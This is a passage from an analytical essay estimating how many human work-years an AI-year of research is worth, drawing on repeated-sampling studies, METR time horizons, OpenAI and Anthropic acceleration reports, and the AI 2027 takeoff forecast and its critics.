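| GLM-5.2, the same tasks, 32 attempts | 72.8% | nearly 100% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, software repairs, 8 attempts | 67.0% | 99.99% | 79.0% |

Under the formula, Tmax-9B should have needed only two attempts to beat one attempt by GLM-5.2. With 32 attempts, it won comfortably on the easier tasks but only roughly matched GLM-5.2's single attempt on a harder set, scoring 61.8% against 62.3%. One attempt by GLM-5.2 was therefore worth about 32 by Tmax-9B on the harder tasks, and fewer on the easier ones.

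The first few attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones, so each further attempt solves fewer. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if a set contains enough very hard problems, the unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts. If α is 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts, and cutting it from 20% to 1% takes about 22,000 times as many. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that the unsolved share levels off at the share of problems that the model never solves.

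Even the last column of the table overstates the weaker models' performance, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's final test. A laboratory doing new research has no such test and must pick an attempt itself. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had language models criticise GPT-5.4 nano's eight repairs for each task and compare them in pairs. The selected repairs were correct for 76.4% of tasks, which kept 78% of the gain from 67.0% to 79.0%.

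Selection worked less well for another model, Qwen3.6-27B. It kept 24% of the gain initially and 40% when the selector was given more of the surrounding code. The extra code raised the selector's edge, its advantage over chance in choosing between a right and a wrong repair, from 4 to 9 percentage points. If votes are independent and each has an edge of σ, a majority of r votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). To guarantee an error below 5%, this bound requires about 940 votes at an edge of 4 points and 185 at 9 points. But votes from the same model are rarely independent, and if the model chooses the wrong answer more often than the right one, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

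Longer reasoning is another way to use more computing on a weaker model. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a single chain of reasoning takes perhaps 300 tokens, while three rounds of self-criticism take 1,600, enough for five fresh attempts. The paper compared several such methods, including debates between copies, with repeated sampling that used the same total amount of computing. None did better than repeated sampling in any of the four settings, and they did significantly worse in six comparisons. Asking the model to pick the best of its own eight answers also made results worse, though for the largest model the loss was only about two points and could have been chance.

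These models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and small models are bad at judging their own work. The result suggests that a forecaster shouldn't count every extra hour of a weak model's thinking as an hour of progress. Larger models may still gain from long reasoning, especially if they were trained to use it.

### Very hard or impossible

Experiments can hardly distinguish a weaker AI that has a tiny chance of making a breakthrough from one that has no chance. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. A model that fails at a problem 10,000 times might still have a one in 100,000 chance of solving it on each attempt. In that case, 69,000 attempts would give it an even chance of solving the problem, and a laboratory with a million copies would probably succeed. If its chance is zero, more copies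 would not help with that problem.

The answer also depends on how a laboratory trains its models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model can get better at solving problems on the first attempt while the set of problems it can solve in 256 attempts shrinks. This would be like turning model A into model B. Users who ask once would see an improvement, but a laboratory that wanted thousands of copies to search for a rare idea might be worse off.

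Using different models may help more than adding copies of one. *KWBench* (2026) tested whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work without a hint. Of the 113 tasks that at least one of the eight best models passed, 44 were passed by exactly one model and only two by all eight. *KWBench* concludes that no single model can cover all the tasks. Some of this could be luck, since each model might pass some of those 44 tasks about an eighth of the time. Giving every model many attempts would distinguish these explanations. Variety also had limits, since all eight models failed another 110 tasks.

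### One laboratory, several conversion rates

The conversion rate therefore depends on the kind of task as well as on the AI. It can be finite for searching and checking, such as finding a bug or trying variants of a training method, but it may not exist for ideas that the weaker worker would never have or wouldn't recognise.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 problems, each of which takes a human researcher a year. An early AI does 95 of them as well as a person. It needs 69 year-long attempts to solve each of another four, and it cannot solve the last. The first 99 problems take it 371 AI-years, so its conversion rate for them is 0.27. The laboratory with a thousand copies at ten times human speed does 833 AI-years of work a month, so it could finish the 99 in about two weeks if nothing else held it up. It would then be stuck until a person or a better AI solved the last one. A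 forecaster who multiplied copies by speed would have expected it to finish all 100 in four days.

For a more capable AI, the error goes the other way. Suppose it has an even chance of solving problems that a good human researcher solves once in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt takes either of them a year's work, each AI-year is worth about 6,900 human work-years on those problems. The same laboratory would do the equivalent of 5.8 million human work-years in a month, provided it could tell which answers were right. For problems that people would never solve, no number of human work-years would be equivalent.

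A forecaster who uses a conversion rate of 1 throughout may therefore expect too much from the first AI researchers and too little from the later ones. The takeoff would then start more slowly than forecast and finish faster.

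## What measurements of AI research work show

Nobody has yet directly measured the conversion rate of AI-years into human work-years. A direct test would give the same research programme to a human laboratory and to a laboratory of AI agents, then compare how much work each needed. Existing studies measure only parts of this conversion, such as the length of tasks an AI can finish, how many hours agents run, how much code they produce, or how fast new models improve.

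### Task length in human hours

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

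METR timed skilled people on a set of software or research tasks, which took them between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of how long the task took people. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on the curve is 50%.

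An AI with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 16 hours. The AI itself may take ten minutes or two days, so an hour of its work isn't necessarily equal to an hour of a person's. Each success also takes two attempts on average, and a person has to check both.

| Length of each attempt | Time to check each attempt | Human hours saved per success | Human hours saved per hour of running |
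|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 14 | 3.5 |
| 20 hours | 1 hour | 14 | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 0 | 0 |

The human times may also be too long. METR's stated times are for a generally skilled programmer, but Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If a laboratory's own expert could do the 16-hour task in 1.6 hours, even two hours of checking the AI's work would take longer than having the expert do the task.

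The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, could complete tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine a logistic curve, which we can use to calculate the implied task lengths at other success rates.

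| Success rate | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 33% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The 95% and 99% rows shouldn't be taken literally, because failures on very short tasks may have causes other than length. But they show why the 50% figure is a poor guide to unsupervised work, where mistakes may stay hidden until the end of a project.

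METR lacks the tasks to measure time horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, it needs long tasks that the model fails as well as ones that it passes. If a model passes nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data almost as well as one of 100 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The lower estimates seem more stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

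### Nine minutes at Google

Forecasters have tried to get past the 16-hour limit with capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal index that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compared estimates of this kind with data on agents doing real work for researchers at AI companies. At 80% success, he put the horizon at Google at about nine minutes, compared with about six hours in the benchmark-based estimate, which was 41 times as long. At OpenAI he put it at 16 minutes, compared with about nine hours, which was 33 times as long.

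Part of this gap comes from how people measured human time. If a specialist would finish METR's tasks in a tenth of the time, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. For the data it published in September, OpenAI relied on estimates of how long a human would take instead of timing people, and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. Real requests can also be vague or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, so the remaining difference probably reflects, at least in part, how much messier real research is than a benchmark.

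A horizon of 16 minutes doesn't imply a low conversion rate, since a researcher who delegates thirty short tasks a day may save many hours. But such a short horizon does suggest that the AI needs a person to divide up the work and notice when a task goes wrong, so its output depends on human labour that the horizon doesn't measure.

### Hours of running and hours of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct count of AI labour in a laboratory. It counts in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of one agent running. By mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

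OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments each than in any earlier month on record, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

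Spending also gives a clue to the value of the agents' labour. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company minimising its costs should get the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each input. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when the company buys 1% more of it. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day, to take an illustrative figure, agents account for 13% of the combined spending on researcher and agents at the median and 64% at the higher level. Leaving experiments aside, 1% more agent time would then add between 0.13% and 0.64% to the work of a researcher with an agent.

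OpenAI pays less than public prices for its own models, so the true shares are lower. Researchers who get agents for free may also waste them. But a laboratory could apply the method every month without asking anyone how productive they feel.

Anthropic's reports are similarly mixed. In September 2026 it reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If that many ran day and night for a year, they would work as many hours as 131,000 people working full time. Yet Anthropic said that Claude "led" only 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. If that 26% had taken no human time, the same staff would have got 35% more done. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude led.

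### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic then let a small outside team examine its data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, including data on unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

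METR's main result concerns output rather than hours. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

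This exceeds Anthropic's own estimates. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figure in the Opus 5.5 system card as at least 1.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, a threshold described in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

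The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls in October, they said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier review of Anthropic's claims, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

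The doubling itself is open to doubt for several reasons. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in public models was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

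Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it's hard to tell by how much.

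### What an agent's day might be worth

We can get a rough conversion rate by combining OpenAI's count of agent labour with METR's estimate of faster progress. The two figures come from different companies, so the result only indicates an order of magnitude.

Suppose effective compute grew 12-fold a year before the acceleration, with computing growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold. If capability indexes rise with the logarithm of effective compute, an index that rises twice as fast implies that effective compute now grows 144-fold a year. If computing still contributes a factor of four, algorithms must improve 36-fold a year. That would have taken about 3.3 years at the old pace, so software is improving 3.3 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, AI alone made software improve about 2.8 times as fast.

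If progress is proportional to labour, agents now add the equivalent of 1.8 human workdays for every day a human works. That takes 3.1 agent-workdays, so each agent-workday is worth about 0.58 human workdays. The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives the following range.

| Growth of the index, relative to its earlier pace | Software speed-up due to AI | Human workdays per agent-workday |
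|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 0.06 |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 0.58 |
| 2.9 times | 4.4 times | 1.1 |

Converting agent-workdays to AI-years requires two more steps. An agent that never stops runs for 4.4 times as many hours a year as a person works, so at 0.58 human workdays per agent-workday, it produces about 2.5 human work-years in a year. If the agent thinks ten times as fast as a person, that year contains ten AI-years, each producing about 0.25 human work-years. Under the same assumptions, the values in the table range from about 0.03 to 0.5 human work-years per AI-year.

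These rates could be too low. Progress probably rises less than proportionally with labour, because of crowding and limited computing. If so, the agents must have contributed more labour to produce the same speed-up. AI was also helping a little before October 2025, and the calculation leaves out that help. But the rates could also be too high, because Anthropic may run many more agents per employee than OpenAI does, which would make each agent worth less.

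A bigger problem for forecasts is that the calculation measures how much 3.1 agent-workdays add to one human workday when people direct the agents. A takeoff forecast in which AI replaces human researchers entirely needs an estimate of what agents would produce without people. METR found that Anthropic's progress came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

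### More code, fewer finished products

Other studies measure AI's effect on developers' output, which is easier to count than research progress. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. AI therefore adds the equivalent of up to 1.8 developers for each human developer when measured by coding activity, but only 0.3, a sixth as much, when measured by releases.

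Releases seem closer to what a conversion rate should measure, because they are finished work. AI companies have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that the time people had to review code then became the limit, an example of Amdahl's law. Counting the code would credit the AI with work still waiting for a reviewer.

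Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. If only accepted research counts, the agents' conversion rate on these projects was zero, no matter how many hours they ran. But two failures can't show that the rate is zero in general, because an AI that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail both projects about 5% of the time. The papers' authors may also have judged an unfamiliar approach too harshly, though they were well placed to notice mistakes.

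In a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), automated researchers did better than the ideas of 28 people. This is good evidence that AI can help with more than coding, but success on one kind of problem doesn't show how well an AI would do if it also had to choose the problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe other mixed results. In one study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in the AI's judgement and execution. AI models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

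These successes and failures may not conflict, because extra attempts help far more when a computer can score each one.

### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Even a low conversion rate might produce a takeoff if each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. In their model, this happens when

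return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. On Epoch AI's index, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points, so they use 6.5 for the last factor. The middle factor then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold of 15% more research productivity per point.

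Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point by comparing two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

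| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Feedback strength (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 2.8 times | 7% | 0.42 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, estimating that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the model above, that would mean a productivity gain of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. So a reader who trusts the employees' reports should think the loop is already more than halfway to the threshold, while one who expects people to exaggerate might agree with Naam.

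The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the return is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold if algorithmic efficiency isn't growing faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

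We can't tell from METR's doubling which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, because a laboratory that keeps adding computing can speed up even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration alone. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining progress is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. In that case, the conversion rate for those tasks could rise quickly while the rate for choosing research directions hardly changed.

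## How many human work-years separate human-level from superhuman AI

Even with an exact conversion rate, a forecaster would still need to know how much research lies between human-level AI and superintelligence. Nobody can measure this in advance. Steven Byrnes thinks it may take no more than 30 human work-years, while the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 implies more than 100,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made the AI 2027 forecast in four steps:

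1. They defined milestones on the way to superintelligence.
2. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how many human-only years the research would take.
3. They estimated the progress multiplier that the AI at each milestone would provide.
4. They ran a simulation that converts the human-only years into calendar time, with the multiplier rising as the AI improves.

### The milestones

The forecast starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, and has three more milestones:

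- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each finishes its tasks 30 times as fast.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing the experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
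- A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median one, on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best researcher is worth four median ones, this AI is worth 16 of the best.
- A superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

| Gap | Human-only years (median) | 80% interval | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier at the end |
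|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 | 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 | 2,000 |

The first row leaves out a 15% chance that the gap is zero.

A superhuman coder may still be poor at deciding what to research, so it isn't necessarily human-level AI. The superhuman AI researcher is a better match, at least within AI research. Starting the interval there would remove only four of the 118 human-only years.

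### Where the human-only years come from

For the gap between coder and researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases:

- The first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one (15%, 0 years). People are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard.
- It might need new training environments that take no more computing to use than the old ones (25%, 2 years).
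- The new training might need more computing than the company has, so researchers would have to make the algorithms more efficient first (30%, about 5 years).
- The gap might require a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data (30%, about 5 years).

The median for the last three cases combined is about four years. The five-year estimate for a scientific advance is based on progress over the past decade, when game-playing AI overcame many similar barriers.

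The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that all AI software research up to the point where an AI matches the company's median researcher is equivalent to about ten years of work at the 2025 pace. They guessed that matching the best researcher would take another five, for a total of 15. The total therefore has to grow by half to get from the median to the best. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice:

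15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 = 18.75

The result depends heavily on the guess of five years. The 80% interval for that guess is one to 25 years, and putting those values into the formula gives 2.3 and about 390 years, a range that covers nearly the whole interval in the table.

They used a similar formula for the last gap, which they estimated to be 1.5 times the size of the one before. With the median inputs, this gives about 80 years. Their simulation, which lets all the guesses vary, has a median of 95 years.

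Human-only years may not make sense as a measure of the last gap, because closing it could depend on ideas that people would never have. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end of their interval, a million years, is probably too high. But they think software improvements could conceivably slow dramatically if researchers never got more computing power.

As a rough check, suppose that a superintelligence needs 100 million times the effective compute of the best human-level AI, the highest of the earlier estimates based on IQ. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, they would provide that gain in about 17 years without any extra computing. The forecast allows 114 human-only years for a similar interval. The larger number isn't absurd, because companies have been hiring quickly and buying more chips to keep up the threefold pace, while a human-only year allows neither.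 But it does suggest that the forecast is fast because of the multipliers rather than a low estimate of the research required.

### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from multiplying several guesses. Fast coding would let a company give all its experimental chips to its most promising project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and waste less computing on bugs (1.2 to 2 times). After two smaller adjustments, the product is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced to 5.

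The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high, so they built up another estimate from surveys.

| Change to the laboratory | Effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast on the same chips | 7 times |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| The researchers are mostly copies of each other | roughly halved |
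| All of these together | 26 times |

The 7 depends on how much research slows down when computing is scarce. Six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because researchers at AI companies rely more on computing. They extrapolated it to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7. (The formula they give actually yields 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly 8.)

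The 2.5 is based on estimates from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all average. Real companies have a mixture, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

In a separate survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to count only software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, and got 24. They were surprised that this was so close to the other estimate of 26. Both estimates use the same 2.5 from the same eight people, however, which makes the agreement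 less impressive.

They also based the next multiplier on answers from those eight people. Counting only the choice of experiments, the median answer for the gap between average and best researchers was a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Extending the pattern to superintelligence would give about 4,400, which they reduced to 2,000 because they expected diminishing returns.

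The forecast therefore uses surveys of a few people to estimate what happens far outside anyone's experience. In December 2025, its authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They argued that forecasters can't avoid this because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### From 118 years to ten months

If the multiplier stayed constant, we could simply divide the human-only years by it. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead let it rise exponentially between milestones. If it increases by the same percentage with each human-only year of progress, from a at the start of a gap to b at the end, then a gap of H human-only years takes

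calendar years = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

| Gap | Human-only years | Calendar years, by the formula | Calendar years, median of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula converts 118 human-only years to about ten months. The simulation gives a lower figure for the first gap because it includes the 15% chance that the gap is zero. This reduces the median to about 3.4 human-only years, or 0.34 calendar years.

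The simulation's median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, from March 2027 to April 2028. This is longer than the sum of the medians for the three gaps because each gap might take much longer than expected but can't take less than zero time. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The takeoff in the scenario itself takes nine months.

The first four human-only years of work take almost half of the ten months, while the last 95 take less than a fifth. Doubling the first gap would add nearly five months, but doubling the last would add only two. Errors in the last gap matter mainly if they are enormous. If that gap were a million human-only years, it would take about 1,700 calendar years, even with multipliers of 250 to 2,000.

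Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates. Three of them gave a combined median of 11.5 human-only years for the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, less than the 19 above. Yet they expected it to take a full calendar year instead of about four months, so they must have expected much smaller multipliers, averaging about 12, compared with about 64 in the forecast.

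### From laboratory years to work-years

Each of the 118 human-only years is a year of work by a whole laboratory. With an assumed staff of 1,000 researchers, the interval contains 118,000 human work-years. A footnote to the forecast implies a staff of about 1,700, which would raise the total to about 200,000 work-years.

Both figures are far below the number of AI-years in the scenario. In October 2027 alone, the company's copies log 1.57 million AI-years, 13 times as many as the 118,000 human work-years that the whole interval would take. The forecast's definitions explain most of the difference. A superhuman AI researcher comes with 30 times as many workers as the human staff, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. It speeds up progress only 25 times. The conversion rate is therefore

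25 ÷ 900 = 0.028

At that rate, it takes 36 AI-years to produce one human work-year of research, however large the human staff is.

Limited computing causes much of this loss, and crowding causes some of it. Over 118 human-only years, human researchers could use the laboratory's chips the whole time. The AI researchers have to make the same progress with ten months of computing, so they spend a lot of extra thought on getting more out of each experiment.

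The figure of 118,000 human work-years also applies only to a laboratory of a thousand people. If λ is 0.48, the value implied by one AI 2027 author, and we ignore computing, a laboratory of a hundred would need about 360 years, or 36,000 human work-years. A team of ten would need about 1,100 years, or 11,000 human work-years.

### Thirty work-years or fewer

Byrnes thinks today's large language models won't lead to superintelligence. He expects researchers to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain. Once this AI can do anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A team of ten could finish even 30 person-years of work in three years without help from AI, so the conversion rate between AI-years and human work-years would hardly matter.

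He contrasted his estimate with the "millions of person-years" in AI 2027, but those are AI-years. A better comparison is the 118,000 human work-years for a laboratory of a thousand. The figure for a team of ten is about 11,000, still more than 300 times his upper estimate.

Byrnes gives several reasons for expecting so little research:

- He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which he locates in the brain's cortex. Researchers who find it will not need to invent thousands of separate tricks.
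- Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. It might seem useless until most of the research was finished.
- An AI that learns as people do wouldn't need engineers to adapt it to every job. People learn new professions without anyone redesigning their brains.
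- He can't think of anything that would hold up progress after that. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing details in about 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

Greenblatt objected that a simple idea can take a long time to find and develop. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them this far took many years of research. He also expects researchers to build weaker versions of the new AI first and combine them with language models, which would make progress more gradual. He added that imitation could help the new AI too, even if brains don't use much of it.

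He also disagreed about what would slow progress. The first versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts, and researchers would have to remove that inefficiency. Well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming computer, somebody would probably use a huge cluster to train an AI that could automate much of AI research.

AlphaZero is not clear evidence for a sudden jump either. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human Go player to a strongly superhuman program took perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expects ten times the computing to add only about 1.2 standard deviations of ability near the top of the human range. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one in Go would take about 38,000 times as much computing.

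Another commenter argued that evolution makes small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's design must consist of many separate improvements. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine one improvement at a time, but a copy of a modern engine built piece by piece may not work until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer if researchers copy the brain, but not if they develop the same abilities in their own way.

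Byrnes replied that people may well build weaker versions first, but only within the last 0 to 30 person-years before superintelligence, and that until then the new AI wouldn't do anything language models couldn't already do. His estimate therefore depends on where the interval starts. Perhaps a brain-like AI needs as much research in total as AI 2027 assumes, but nearly all of it happens before the AI can do anything that language models can't.

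One AI 2027 author disagreed even with this, and considered thousands of person-years a minimum. Byrnes's only example of the kind of AI he describes is the human brain. Greenblatt's position seems more plausible to me as a default, since most technologies are useful before they are finished, but it doesn't rule out the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects.

### A model without human-only years

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, replaced its AI 2027 method with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model simulates how a company's programmers, AI agents and computing power improve its software, and how better software then improves the agents. The earlier method relied on forecasters' guesses of how many human-only years each gap would take.

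The model has three stages. In the first, AI gets better at coding until an automated coder can replace all of a company's programmers. In the second, AI gets better at "research taste", which means choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, the company no longer needs human researchers, and AI continues towards superintelligence.

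Whether the last stage speeds up depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, that ratio would be 1.2 if only research taste improved. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about six and a half months with a ratio of 0.7, but more than four years with a ratio of 1.2.

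Progress in the actual simulations is faster than this, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. Even so, the model usually predicts a slower takeoff than the old model did. It gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the AI 2027 median.

Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and manufacturing.

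In this model, growing computing power replaces some of the work that extra researchers would otherwise have to do. The amount of research needed therefore depends on how fast the company buys chips, so the model can't be summarised as a single number of human work-years.

### The 2026 forecasts

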